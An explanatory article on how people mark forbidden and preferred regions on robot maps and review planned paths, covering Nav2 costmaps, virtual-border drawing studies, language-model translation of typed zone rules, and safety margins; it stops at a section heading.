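# Human approval of robot paths: drawing constraints on a map and reviewing candidate trajectories

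## How a robot plans on a known map and where a person's approval fits

Mobile robots carry parts through factories, move goods in warehouses and deliver supplies in hospitals. They usually work in buildings that somebody has already mapped, so software can compute a route before the robot moves. This lets a person draw on the map where the robot must not go or should preferably go, look at the routes the software then proposes, and approve one.

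The value of such an approval depends on how the robot plans and drives. Nav2, open-source navigation software for ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System), is a convenient example. Both companies and laboratories use it.

### The map and the robot's place on it

A known map is a stored floor plan or terrain model, made before the task, on which the robot locates itself and plans. People usually make one by driving a robot through the building while its laser scanner measures the distance to the walls. Software lines up each scan with earlier ones to estimate how far the robot has moved. Small errors accumulate, so when the robot returns to a place it has already scanned, the software uses the match to correct its estimate of the whole route. ENPM605's *L13* (2026), a robotics course lecture, describes this procedure, called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping).

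The result is an image. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains that, under Nav2's default settings, dark pixels stand for occupied space, light pixels for free floor, and anything in between for unknown space. The image shows walls and floor but not what a room is for.

The robot then has to estimate its position on the map. Its wheel sensors give a smooth estimate of its motion, called odometry, but that estimate drifts. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes the usual correction, a program called AMCL, which uses a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about the robot's position, compares the laser readings expected at each one with the real readings, and gives more weight to the guesses that match. The boundaries a person draws exist only on the map, so if the position estimate is 20 cm off, the robot will place every boundary 20 cm off too.

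### The costmap

Planning software searches a costmap rather than the map image itself. A costmap is a grid laid over the map in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to cross. In ROS 2, the cells are typically 5 cm square and the numbers run from 0 to 255, according to *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023), a survey by the maintainers of the navigation software. A value of 254 stands for an obstacle and 255 for unknown space.

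Several layers contribute to the numbers. The static layer copies the stored map. The obstacle layer adds whatever the sensors are measuring at the moment. The inflation layer then surrounds each obstacle with a band of extra cost, so that the planner keeps the robot's body away from it. Macenski and colleagues give the formula for the band:

cost = 253 × e^(−ω(d − r))

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, r is the robot's radius and ω sets how steeply the cost falls. The example settings in Nav2's *Costmap 2D* use a robot radius of 0.22 m, ω = 1 and a band 0.55 m wide. The cost is then 253 where the robot would just touch the wall, about 180 at the edge of the band and zero beyond it. A planner that minimizes cost will therefore stay half a metre from the walls wherever there is space.

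The grid can hold both hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint gives a cell an obstacle's value, so no valid path crosses it. A soft constraint adds cost when broken, so the planner may break it if doing so saves enough cost elsewhere. A region that a person draws can be either kind. In the drawings that Nav2 reads, a value of 100 marks areas the robot will never enter, and values from 1 to 99 mark areas it may enter at added cost. The planner's cost formula determines how long a detour the robot will take to avoid an area with a given value.

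### The route and the steering

One program, the global planner, computes the whole route. Another, the local controller, steers the robot from moment to moment and may depart from that route.

All of the global planners in Nav2 extend Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches outward from the cell at one end of the route, always continuing the partial route with the lowest total weight so far, until it reaches the other end. Macenski and colleagues ran five of these planners on 1,000 random pairs of start and goal in a cluttered map of 10,000 square metres, and they took between 39 and 94 milliseconds per route on a desktop processor. A computer can produce dozens of routes in the time a person needs to look at one, so the person's attention is the main limit on an approval process.

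The planner outputs a path, which is the line the robot follows. A trajectory also includes the time at which the robot will be at each point. In the standard arrangement, the controller supplies the timing. *OpenPodcar2* (2026), which documents an open-source research vehicle, describes controllers as turning a spatial path into a temporal trajectory. A reviewer should know which of the two is on the screen, because a path can show that the robot will pass the canteen door but not that it will do so at noon.

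The controller has its own costmap, which in Nav2's example settings is a 3 m by 3 m window that moves with the robot and updates five times a second, while the map-wide grid updates once a second. The controller uses this window and the planned path to compute a stream of speed and turning commands. Some controllers steer around a box on the floor, while others stay on the path and stop until the box is gone or a new route arrives. Macenski and colleagues recommend this exact path following for industrial sites where robots run along approved corridors and safety is the priority.

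A robot told to follow a planned line exactly still deviates from it somewhat. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, drove a one-tenth-scale car through a cardboard corridor with a median free width of 67 cm, using three line-following controllers and two planners. The gap between the planned and driven lines was 34 to 144 mm, at worst about a fifth of the corridor's width. An external camera system tracked the car's position, so poor localization explains little of that gap. A robot in a real building will have localization error as well.

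A hard constraint applies only to the program that receives it, so marking a region does not necessarily close it to the robot. According to Nav2, if the region is only in the global costmap, the planner will route around it but nothing stops the controller from cutting through. If it is only in the local costmap, the controller will keep out, but the planned path may still cross it. The recommended practice is to put the region in both costmaps.

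Robots that steer with a neural network can still use a conventional planner to choose the route. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) tests a learned navigation policy on industrial robots this way. The planner computes one route per goal, and the network receives points along that route one at a time, so a person can still inspect the route on a map.

### Where the approval comes in

By default, nobody inspects the planned path. In the standard Nav2 arrangement, which Saeed and colleagues used, a coordinating program requests a path from the planner with one command and passes it to the controller with another. An added approval step goes between those two commands.

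Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, built a system of this kind and tested it with 31 people on a simulated factory floor. Trained staff normally write the traffic rules for industrial robots. The wider project, according to the University of Waterloo's *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning*, aims to let people without that expertise do it. The process runs in this order:

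1. The person marks regions on the map. A forbidden region is closed to the robot, and a preferred region is an area or lane the robot should use when it can. Together with any speed limits, these marks make up the drawn rules.
2. The planner computes a path for the task that obeys all the drawn rules.
3. The interface shows candidates, meaning several paths or trajectories for the same task. Wilde and colleagues show two at a time, each with its duration and a list of the rules it breaks, and highlight the broken rules on the map. Any such display of a planned motion before the robot carries it out is a preview.
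4. The person approves a candidate or revises the rules. In this system the choice is itself the revision: someone who picks a faster path through an area they had asked the robot to avoid has revealed that the area matters less to them than the time saved.
5. The robot executes the approved path.

Steps 3 and 4 can repeat, up to 20 times in this study. While the person considers other candidates, the robot can drive the path they last preferred, since it already has their approval.

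### What a person knows that the sensors cannot show

A laser scanner can detect an obstacle, but not how long it will stay there or whether the robot is allowed to use an empty aisle. In *Natural-Language to Nav2*, Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) list examples of what only the operator knows: an aisle reserved for loading, a corridor closed for one shift, a passage that is normally off limits but open in an emergency. Their operators type rules in English instead of drawing them, but the rules still become regions in the same costmap.

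The team also measured how much time such knowledge saves. They blocked the direct corridor in a small physical maze and sent a robot across ten times with the closure entered as a rule and ten times without. Without the rule, the robot drove up to the blockage before turning to another route, and the trip averaged 62 seconds. With the rule, it planned around the closure from the start and averaged 40 seconds. In another test, a fire alarm lifted the ban on a shortcut, which cut the trip from 46 seconds to 27. The passage was physically clear in both conditions, so no sensor could have distinguished them. Both tests used fixed layouts and compared the robot with one that never received the operator's information, so the savings show the value of that information but give little evidence for any particular way of entering it.

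Privacy is another thing a scanner cannot measure. *[Nav2] New Binary Costmap Filter*, an announcement from the software's developers, describes a way to mark sensitive areas such as bathrooms so that the robot's cameras switch off inside them, with a hospital map as the example. In the scenario that Wilde and colleagues gave their participants, break rooms were closed to robots and some zones had heavy pedestrian traffic. With Nav2's example settings, which enter obstacles into the costmap only when they are within 2.5 m of the scanner, a robot would register a crowd only on reaching it. Somebody who works in the building knows hours ahead that the corridor by the canteen will be full at noon.

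### Two reasons to review a route

People review routes for two purposes, and it is easy to run them together.

One purpose of human approval is to fit the route to people's wishes. Wilde and colleagues assume that the robot can already drive safely, and they told their participants that it avoids obstacles by itself. They address the problem that people may still dislike a safe route, or that it may ignore the customs of the site. The person's preference is the standard here, so someone who accepts a broken rule to save a minute has not made a mistake, unless safety regulations make that rule mandatory.

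The other purpose is to catch dangerous errors, and here a reviewer can be plainly wrong. Chae and colleagues had four language models translate 150 typed instructions into rules. Automatic checks rejected many faulty translations but let through between 3 and 20 per model, 40 in total. Six of those 40 left out something the operator had asked for, either a forbidden region or a rule to keep away from people. The checks could not detect these omissions because the remaining rules were consistent with one another. The operator could, so the team suggests a preview that shows the instruction beside the rules the system derived from it. The operator would review these rules before any route exists, but this still relies, as a review of routes does, on a person who knows what they meant.

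Choosing a preferred route and catching a dangerous one can look identical on the screen. A path that crosses part of a marked area is a reasonable shortcut if the user only wanted a quiet corner left alone, but a serious error if forklifts load there. Choosing a route requires only a preference, while spotting a bad one requires attention, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes people less likely to check carefully. Evidence that people are happy with the routes they pick therefore does not show that they would stop a dangerous one.

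Trust, which is what people say or feel about the robot, is also confused with reliance, which is what they let it do. Wilde and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire that asked participants how far they trusted the robot to carry out its tasks. Reliance appears in behaviour, such as whether a supervisor reads a preview before approving it. A busy supervisor may distrust the robot and still approve every route it offers. In earlier simulations, the same team had modelled a low-trust user as someone who draws many rules, and so treated behaviour as a sign of trust. Their real participants drew from 10 to 38 rules and did not fall into such types.

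### Four routes across a warehouse

Suppose a robot must cross a warehouse in which the user has marked one area to avoid. The mark is a soft constraint, so the planner may cross the area if the gain is large enough. It finds four routes:

| Route | Travel time | Marked cells crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 seconds | 5 |
| B | 75 seconds | 2 |
| C | 85 seconds | 1 |
| D | 90 seconds | 0 |

The cells here are squares much larger than the 5 cm cells of a real costmap, which keeps the counts small. All four routes are free of physical obstacles. The user has not told the planner how many extra seconds of travel it should accept to avoid a marked cell.

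## Ways to mark forbidden and preferred regions

Someone has to mark the area of the warehouse on the map before a planner can evaluate a shortcut through it. A person can draw the area on a screen, point it out on the warehouse floor, or type a rule and let the software find the region, as Chae and colleagues' operators did. In each case, the planner needs a set of map coordinates and a value for the cells inside them. The methods differ mainly in how much the user has to do to find those coordinates.

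### Drawing on a screen map

Sprute's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in Traditional and Smart Home Environments*, reviewed the existing methods and treated sketching on a screen map as the one a new method would have to outperform.

Factory interfaces such as the one Wilde and colleagues tested let the user outline a region to avoid as a polygon, give each one-way lane a direction and attach a number to each speed zone. The directions and numbers can be wrong even when the marks are in the right place. For example, a user who draws a correctly placed one-way lane from the wrong end sends traffic the wrong way.

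The software converts the drawing into coordinates by multiplying each position in the image by the cell size and adding the map's origin. On a map with 2.5 cm cells, like those in Sprute's experiments, 200 cells make 5 m. Drawing with a finger is less precise. A 7-inch tablet is about 15 cm wide, so if a 10 m room fills the screen, a fingertip covers roughly 65 cm of floor.

Matching the map to the room is harder. A laser scanner's map shows walls and table legs but no carpet, so a user who wants to keep a robot off the carpet has to estimate where the carpet is from the walls. If the user is facing the bottom of the map, left and right are also reversed, and they have to rotate the map in their head. One of Sprute's participants was so confused about how the map corresponded to the room that they could not draw the border correctly.

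### Tracing a border on the floor

Sprute and several co-authors developed methods that let the user mark the real floor instead. They call the resulting boundary a virtual border.

In the earliest version, the user leads the robot around the region. Sprute, Rasch and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots*, used a 10 cm cube with printed patterns that the robot's camera recognizes. One pattern makes the robot follow the cube, a second makes it also record its positions, and a third ends the recording. The recorded positions form a polygon on the map.

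*This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer. The camera detects a small, bright, red, roughly circular spot, a depth sensor measures its distance, and the robot drives towards it. The border is still the path the robot drives, because the camera covers too little floor to capture the whole line. The robot's movement also shows the user where the border runs.

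When a robot records a border using its estimated position, any localization error goes into the map too. Some of this error may be harmless. If the error is the same every time the robot visits a spot, it cancels out and the robot still turns away at the right place. Errors that vary from visit to visit do not cancel.

*Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) lets users mark borders without involving the robot. The user aims the centre of a tablet's camera image at a point on the floor and taps to mark it. The tablet, which has a depth sensor, locates the point in its own 3D model of the room and converts it to the robot's map. Someone must first align the model with the map by hand. In the experiments this alignment was slightly rotated, which rotated every border as well. A rotation of 2 degrees moves a point 5 m from the centre by 17 cm.

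Users cannot see this error by looking at the border on the tablet. The software draws the border over the camera image by reversing the conversion that put it on the map, so it appears on the edge of the carpet even when it is in the wrong place on the robot's map. However, the tablet also overlays the robot's map, so a user who sees that the mapped walls don't line up with the real ones can tell that the border may be wrong too.

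### Accuracy and speed

In the *Virtual Borders* experiment, 15 people with little robotics experience each used all three methods to keep a robot off a carpet measuring 2 m by 1.25 m. The team measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the drawn and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. Another user marked ten regions, with borders from 4 to 13 m long, five times per method, and became practised in the process.

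| Method | Accuracy, 15 novices | Time, 15 novices | Accuracy, practised user | Time, practised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed markers | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
| Augmented-reality tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

The methods were about equally accurate, and the tablet was around three times as fast because nobody had to wait for a robot. The novices' scores are better than they look, since an outline 16 cm outside the carpet on every side would score 68.5%. The index would give the same score to an outline 13 cm inside the carpet, although that is a more serious mistake for a forbidden region because it lets the robot onto the carpet, whereas the larger outline keeps the robot off some usable floor.

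Sprute's thesis adds screen drawing to that comparison. Fifteen people marked three regions both on a screen map and with the augmented-reality tablet, while another fifteen used the laser pointer. For the carpet, the screen sketches averaged 57.3%, compared with 73.7% for augmented reality and 77.3% for the laser, and they varied far more from person to person.

Sketching was faster than augmented reality for the carpet and slower for a single line across a doorway, with no clear difference for the third region. In a separate test with one user, each extra metre of border added about 0.1 seconds on the screen, 2.9 seconds with augmented reality and 9.2 seconds with the laser.

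Twenty-five people tried all three methods and could name as many favourites as they wanted. All 25 chose augmented reality, nine chose the laser and three chose the screen. The screen got its lowest rating for feedback, probably because people could not see whether the border was where they wanted it, Sprute suggests. *A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (2019), the journal report of this test, includes the printed markers and also ranks the tablet first.

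These results probably understate what a good screen interface can do. Sprute found no open-source version of the screen method and used a simple graphics editor instead. The carpet was also visible on the floor but missing from the map, which favours methods that work on the floor. Closing a corridor on a screen is easier when its walls are on the map. *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021), a trust experiment, compared plastic cones, map clicks and a phone's augmented reality for marking the same four-cornered region, and the marked areas agreed to within about 4%.

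Headsets have also outperformed flat maps in two studies. *MRHaD* (Taki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) let operators draw restricted zones in the air above the real floor and found this more efficient and more accurate than editing a 2D map. *AR Point&Click* (Gu, Croft and Cosgun, 2022) found that people pointed more accurately through a headset than on a tablet map, although they were choosing single destinations, not regions.

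Marking a border with a laser pointer is much faster when ceiling cameras track the spot. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) used three such cameras in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*. Their software discards stray reflections, merges detections within 10 cm of each other and joins the remaining points into a line. Fifteen users finished 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as with the robot's camera alone. Accuracy improved for the carpet, fell slightly for one of the other two areas and was unchanged for the third. Errors in calibrating the cameras shift the border, just as errors in aligning the tablet did.

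### Closing the outline and choosing a side

A line on a map does not determine which side is forbidden. Sprute and colleagues therefore define a virtual border as three things: the boundary points, a seed point that the user places on the side to change, and a value δ for the cells there. The software finds the area A that is connected to the seed without crossing the border or a wall, and updates the map M:

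M_new(x, y) = δ if (x, y) is in A, and M_old(x, y) otherwise

Setting δ to 1 closes the area, and setting it to 0 reopens it. Sprute suggests that 0.75 could mean "avoid unless necessary", which would make the region a soft constraint, but did not test this.

The boundary may be a closed loop or an open line. If it is open, the software extends both ends in a straight line until they reach a wall. This is convenient for closing off a room at its doorway. In one test task, a line 0.7 m long closed off a room of about 8 square metres. The laser system distinguishes loops from open lines by the gap between the first and last points. If a user traces most of the way around a carpet but stops too early, the system will treat the track as an open line, extend it across the room and close off a different area. Screen tools have a similar weakness because the user fills the region as if with a paint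 bucket, and a gap in the outline lets the fill spread over the rest of the floor.

People also chose the wrong side. In the ceiling-camera study, 8 of 90 attempts failed, all because of a misplaced seed point. The hardest task was to confine a cleaning robot to a dirty corner, which meant forbidding everything except that corner. Some participants put the seed in the corner, which would have forbidden the corner and left everywhere else open to the robot.

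Half of those attempts used a display that showed the map and the border. The success rate was 91.1% both with and without the display, but with only four failures per condition, the study could not have detected a modest benefit. The display showed the finished region only after the user had saved it, and some participants noticed their mistake only after the experiment. A preview that shades the forbidden side and shows a sample route beside it before the user saves might help users catch more of these errors.

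### Drawing the path itself

A user who knows where the robot should go can draw its path instead of marking regions. *MRReP* (Taki, Kobayashi and Uranishi, 2026) presents a system for drawing the path on the real floor. The user wears a headset that shows a cursor on the floor, and pinches two fingers together to draw. The software stores a point each time the cursor has moved 20 cm, and places a goal at the end of the line when the user releases the pinch.

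To convert the points to map coordinates, the headset scans a QR code placed at the origin of the robot's map. An error in the code's measured angle rotates the whole path around the code, so points farther from it are displaced more. When the user presses "send" and confirms, the points go to Nav2, where a substitute global planner passes them to the controller as the route to follow. Taki and colleagues describe no processing step that checks the line for collisions, so the user has to do this instead of the planner.

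Sixteen people aged 19 to 28 copied two lines taped on the floor, one straight and one with several 45-degree turns. Each person used both the headset and a laptop, where they drew the path on a 2D map with a mouse. The team widened each drawn line into a strip and measured its overlap with the correct strip using the F1 score, which drops when the drawn strip strays outside the correct one or misses part of it.

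| Median result | Laptop map | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, straight line | 70.3% | 88.1% |
| F1 score, line with turns | 56.5% | 83.4% |
| Time, straight line | 29.6 s | 53.0 s |
| Time, line with turns | 47.2 s | 69.3 s |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 51.3 | 75.0 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 61.5 | 47.7 |

The headset was more accurate than the laptop but slower, although the difference in time was statistically significant only for the straight line. Users rated the headset as less work overall, even though it tired their arms and misrecognized some gestures. Straight lines drawn on the laptop often stopped short of the goal, and the error grew with distance from the start, as would be expected if users misjudged the map's scale.

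As in the carpet tests, the target was on the floor, not on the map. The experiment shows that people copy a line better when they can see it, which helps someone standing in the aisle. A dispatcher who thinks in terms of the floor plan and wants the robot to take the south corridor may have no such line to copy.

### Setting limits on an automatic planner

Users can also give the planner a few limits and let it plan the rest of the route. Lin and Goodrich tested this with simulated drone flights in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (2015). Their 26 participants, all college students, planned one-hour flights to find a missing person, using a map of where the person was likely to be. In the harder of two scenarios, a second map showed where vegetation would make the person difficult to spot.

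The user could set an endpoint for the next stretch of the flight and move a slider to set its length in minutes. The planner redrew its suggestion as the slider moved. Once satisfied, the user approved the stretch and moved on to the next, until the whole hour was planned. For comparison, the same people also flew the route by hand with arrow keys and assembled routes from ready-made spirals, straight lines and back-and-forth sweeps.

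Lin and Goodrich scored each flight by the probability of finding the person, as a percentage of the best flight anyone planned in that scenario. Setting limits averaged 94.6%, fixed patterns 72.8% and manual flying 59.4%. Participants found setting limits no more demanding than using patterns, and they answered chat messages, a side task, equally well with all three methods.

The planner working alone scored 96.1% in the easier scenario and 78.3% in the harder one. When users could set limits, 23 of the 26 beat it in the easier scenario and 24 did in the harder one. The users had no information that the planner lacked, but they compensated for its fast algorithm, which finds imperfect routes. A slower algorithm came close to the users in the easier scenario and beat them by about five points in the harder one. Lin and Goodrich conclude that better planning might matter more than interaction.

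In another test, the fast planner was given a single endpoint, and the best of its three attempts scored over 98% in both scenarios. Only two users beat it in the first scenario and four in the second, though most participants had given the planner more instructions. A little well-placed guidance worked better than close control, although the people who chose the endpoint knew the algorithm well.

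Participants did not always like leaving the route to the planner. If someone set an endpoint in one area, the planner might route most of the flight through another because that route scored higher. Some participants used the slider to try to counteract the planner. In the final survey, 65% said that setting limits had produced the best routes, yet 69% preferred the patterns. Only the pattern tool had an undo button, which may partly explain the preference.

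### What each kind of mark leaves to the planner

A forbidden region rules out some routes and lets the planner choose among the rest. It applies to every later task, so one polygon can stay in use for months. A drawn path specifies the whole route, but only for one journey. A site with ten stations has 45 pairs to connect, and few people would want to draw 45 paths and redraw them whenever a shelf moves. Lanes fall between these two methods, as do systems that match a rough sketch to a network of routes already stored in the robot.

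Small drawing errors matter more for paths than for regions. If a user draws a path 15 cm too far to the left, the robot will try to drive 15 cm too far to the left. The same error in a region's edge has no effect unless a route runs along that edge, and users can allow for it by drawing the region slightly too large. In a narrow aisle, however, the extra margin can block the way.

A user who marks regions has to think of every place the robot should avoid, and can easily miss some. When the user closes one area, the planner may send the robot somewhere worse that nobody thought to mark. A user who draws a path chooses every metre of it, but can overlook an obstacle or a shorter route that the planner would have found.

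Errors in drawn regions can also take longer to notice than errors in paths. A reviewer can see the whole path on the screen before the robot moves, but a region drawn on the wrong side of a doorway may cause no trouble for weeks, until a delivery takes the robot there.

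## How a marked region changes the planned path

A drawn region affects the route only through the values it adds to the costmap. Nav2 converts the polygon into these values in several steps, and some of its default settings can change or remove the effect the user intended.

### From corners to cells

Suppose the user draws a rectangle 2 m long and 1 m wide in front of a loading bay. The program described in Nav2's *Vector Object Server* receives it as four pairs of coordinates and a value from 0 to 100, and fills in a grid of 5 cm cells. The rectangle covers 800 cells, and the default value of 100 closes them to the robot. The other cells are treated as unknown and don't change the costmap.

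Another program, the keepout filter, copies the grid into the costmap and rescales its values, so that 50 becomes 127 and 100 becomes 254. The costmap also uses 254 for obstacles, so the planner treats the rectangle as a wall.

When two shapes overlap, the newer one replaces the older by default. If a user forbids the loading bay and later draws a larger "avoid if possible" area over it, with a value of 30, the robot can be routed through the bay again. Another setting keeps the highest value. The *Nav2 virtual layer plugin*, an add-on for drawing shapes while the robot is running, always keeps the highest value.

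Users can also paint regions onto a copy of the map image, but a grey meant as a soft constraint may have no effect. Nav2's default mode treats mid-grey as unknown space, which the filter skips. The user has to select "scale" mode to keep intermediate shades.

The software cannot reward the robot for using a preferred region because no cell can have a negative cost, so it has to raise the cost of the rest of the floor. Nav2's instructions for "preferred lanes" go further and mark everything outside the lanes as occupied. This is a hard constraint, so a robot has no permitted way around a pallet that blocks its lane. Giving the rest of the floor a value of about 25 would be closer to a preference. With NavFn, one of Nav2's planners, that value roughly doubles the cost of travel outside the lanes, so the robot will use a lane unless the direct route is less than half as long.

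### When several costs meet in one cell

A cell may lie near a wall, inside a soft region and next to a person all at once. Chae and colleagues combine the costs by taking the highest:

C(x) = max{C_sensor(x), C_keepout(x), C_soft(x), C_object(x)}

The last term covers people the camera has detected. Nav2's own filter (Merzlyakov, *keepout_filter.cpp*) uses the same rule and overwrites a known cost only with a higher one, so drawing a low-cost region over a wall cannot make the wall passable.

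The rule can also cancel a soft constraint. With the example settings for the band of extra cost around obstacles, every cell within 55 cm of a wall already has a cost of about 180 or more. A soft region with a cost of 120 has no effect on those cells, which fill any corridor up to 1.1 m wide. The user sees a shaded corridor on the screen, but the planner computes the same route as before. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives a default decay rate of 10, while the example settings use 1. With the default rate and the same robot, the cost of the band falls below 120 about 30 cm from the wall, so the soft region raises the cost in the middle of the corridor.

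### Room for the robot's body

Some planners look up the cost under the robot's centre first, and skip the slower check of its whole outline if that cost is low. This works near walls because the inflation layer has already surrounded them with high costs. It can fail near drawn regions, which Nav2 does not inflate by default. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns that such a planner will keep the robot's centre out of the region but not its edges. A round robot 44 cm wide could then overhang the boundary by up to 22 cm.

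Running an inflation layer after the keepout filter fixes this. PAL Robotics' *costmap filters*, a page in the robot maker's manual, lists the steps in that order. Chae and colleagues put their own keepout layer before the ordinary inflation layer, which has the same effect. They compared the two arrangements in simulation and found no difference in any of 45,384 cells in and around a forbidden zone.

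### How long a detour a soft cost is worth

NavFn converts a soft cost into distance with a formula given in Nav2's *navfn.hpp*, part of its source code:

cost of crossing a cell = 50 + 0.8 × costmap value

A free cell therefore counts as 50, and a cell with the highest soft cost, 252, counts as about 252, or five times as much. Crossing a 2 m strip of these cells counts the same as driving 10 m over free floor, so the robot will cross the strip if the way around is more than 8 m longer.

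The warehouse example shows how much depends on the number. A forbidden region rules out routes A, B and C, which all cross at least one marked cell, and leaves only D. If the region is a soft constraint, the planner adds a penalty in seconds for every marked cell and picks the lowest total:

| Route | Travel time | Marked cells | Total at 6 seconds per cell | Total at 8 seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
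| A | 60 s | 5 | 90 s | 100 s |
| B | 75 s | 2 | **87 s** | 91 s |
| C | 85 s | 1 | 91 s | 93 s |
| D | 90 s | 0 | 90 s | **90 s** |

With a penalty of 6 seconds, the robot takes route B and crosses two marked cells, but at 8 seconds it takes route D and avoids the marked cells. The switch comes at 7.5 seconds. Few people could state their own penalty that precisely, so Wilde and colleagues' system estimates it from the routes a user picks.

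Suppose the marked cells are 1 m squares and the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, so it crosses each one in 2 seconds. A 6-second penalty makes a marked cell four times as costly as free floor, which requires a soft cost of about 188 in NavFn. An 8-second penalty makes it five times as costly and requires 250, just under NavFn's limit. A user who would accept a 20-second detour to avoid each cell cannot enter that as a soft cost and would have to forbid the region.

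The same drawing can also produce a different route if the planner changes. Nav2's *Smac 2D Planner* applies its own multiplier to cell costs, 2.0 by default, so a site that changes planners should recheck its soft regions.

### Zones from typed instructions

In Chae and colleagues' system, operators refer to zones by name. The system stores each zone's outline in advance, and an operator types an instruction, for example to avoid Zone A for the next half hour. A language model turns the instruction into a structured list of destinations, closed zones, costs and time limits. Other software looks up the outlines, so the model never has to generate coordinates. Discouraged zones can have any cost up to 252, because NavFn treats 253 as an obstacle.

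The team compared the four language models with a conventional program that searches for keywords. The 150 instructions ranged from direct orders to indirect hints. A separate set contained 100 self-contradictory instructions, such as requiring the robot to pass through a zone and also forbidding it to enter.

| Translator | Correct rules accepted (of 150) | Wrong rules accepted (of 150) | Wrong rules that omitted a requested restriction | Contradictions blocked (of 100) |
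|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 44 | 101 | not reported | 24 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 2 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 1 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 1 | 100 |

The system rejected the remaining instructions. The keyword program handled 18 of the 30 most direct instructions correctly but only 3 of the 30 indirect ones. Qwen3.5-9B handled all 30 of the most direct instructions and 28 of the indirect ones correctly. All four models are small enough to run on a workstation with an 8 GB graphics card, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. The research team wrote the test instructions with help from AI, and operators' own wording could be harder to interpret.

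Of the models' 40 wrong rules, 25 added a zone to pass through or something to avoid that the operator had not mentioned. This could cause a detour or leave the robot without a route, but somebody would probably notice. An omission is harder to spot. In Qwen3.5-9B's only case, the instruction closed Zone C, but the accepted rule left it open and included everything else.

In the contradiction test, Llama detected only 45 of the 100 conflicts, and the automatic checks caught most of the rest by comparing the parts of each rule. The checks cannot catch a conflict if the model has already dropped one of the two requirements.

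A closure may also end sooner than the operator expects. Permanent and timed closures carry over from one mission to the next, but an ordinary closure lasts only for the mission it came with. An operator who closes an aisle in one instruction and starts a new mission in the next may wrongly assume the aisle is still closed.

The team tested routes separately, using rules it knew to be correct, with ten runs per condition. In a simulated warehouse of about 26 m by 42 m, closing a blocked aisle on the map in advance cut the average trip from 114 seconds to 86. In the physical maze, soft costs led the robot to take a corridor with a small box in it instead of one occupied by another robot, which cut the trip from 56 seconds to 43. Marking a zone around a detected person cut another maze trip from 42 seconds to 32.

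The benefit depends heavily on the layout. The fire-alarm permission that saved about 20 seconds in the maze saved only 5 in the warehouse, where the usual detour was short.

### Why the robot can still enter a closed zone

Chae and colleagues' system adds zones only to the global costmap, so they affect the planned route but do not constrain the controller. Suppose there is a pallet on a planned path that runs beside a closed zone. The controller's costmap contains the pallet but not the zone, so a controller that steers around obstacles may go through the zone if that is the easiest way around the pallet.

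Nav2's tutorial on drawn shapes also adds the shapes only to the global costmap, so a site that copies the example will have the same gap unless it adds them to the local costmap as well.

If the robot is inside a forbidden region, perhaps because the user drew the region around a parked robot, every cell around it counts as an obstacle and the planner may find no way out. Nav2 has an option, off by default, that lowers the cost of forbidden cells to 252 while the robot is inside one, so that it can leave. Merzlyakov's code lowers the cost of every forbidden cell it updates at that moment, not just those in the robot's region, so the path out of one forbidden region could lead through another.

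### Position errors and safety margins

Inflation leaves room for the robot's body but not for errors in its position. A designer can estimate the extra margin by adding up the errors. Suppose the position estimate is off by up to 10 cm, the user draws the boundary up to 15 cm from where it should be, and the robot strays up to 14 cm from its planned line, the largest gap that Saeed and colleagues measured on their model car. If all three errors are in the same direction, the robot could be up to 39 cm from where the user intended. Independent errors rarely line up like this, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives about 23 cm.

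In a passage 1.2 m wide between two forbidden regions, the worst-case margin of 39 cm on each side leaves 42 cm, so a robot 44 cm wide no longer fits. The smaller margin would leave about 74 cm.

Neither margin helps if the robot's position estimate is far off. In a warehouse with rows of identical shelves, the estimate can settle on the wrong aisle, and the robot then misplaces every forbidden region by metres.

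### Whether a zone counts as a safety function

ISO 3691-4 is the main international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include many warehouse robots. It requires safety functions to reach a set performance level, a grade for how rarely a function may fail dangerously. Detecting people in the truck's way has to reach level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

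In machine safety, a safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of harm. Whether a drawn zone is a safety function therefore depends on what the site relies on it for. If a robot strays into a forbidden break room, its scanner still detects people and the robot stops, so the zone is a matter of convenience. A zone in front of an open stairwell can be a safety function, because a scanner that scans horizontally across the floor cannot detect the drop, and nothing else may stop the robot.

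An ordinary Nav2 region is poorly suited to the second job because it relies on a position estimate with no guaranteed limit on its error, and it fails open. If the drawing never reaches the keepout filter, Merzlyakov's code logs a warning every two seconds and leaves the costmap unchanged, so the planner treats the region as free floor. The code also leaves the costmap unchanged, and logs an error, if it cannot determine how the drawing lines up with the costmap. A reviewer might notice a route through the region, but only if the display takes the region from the user's drawing and the task leads the robot that way. The stairwell needs a barrier, or a sensor and brake system built and certified for the purpose.

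### Guiding a planner that samples at random

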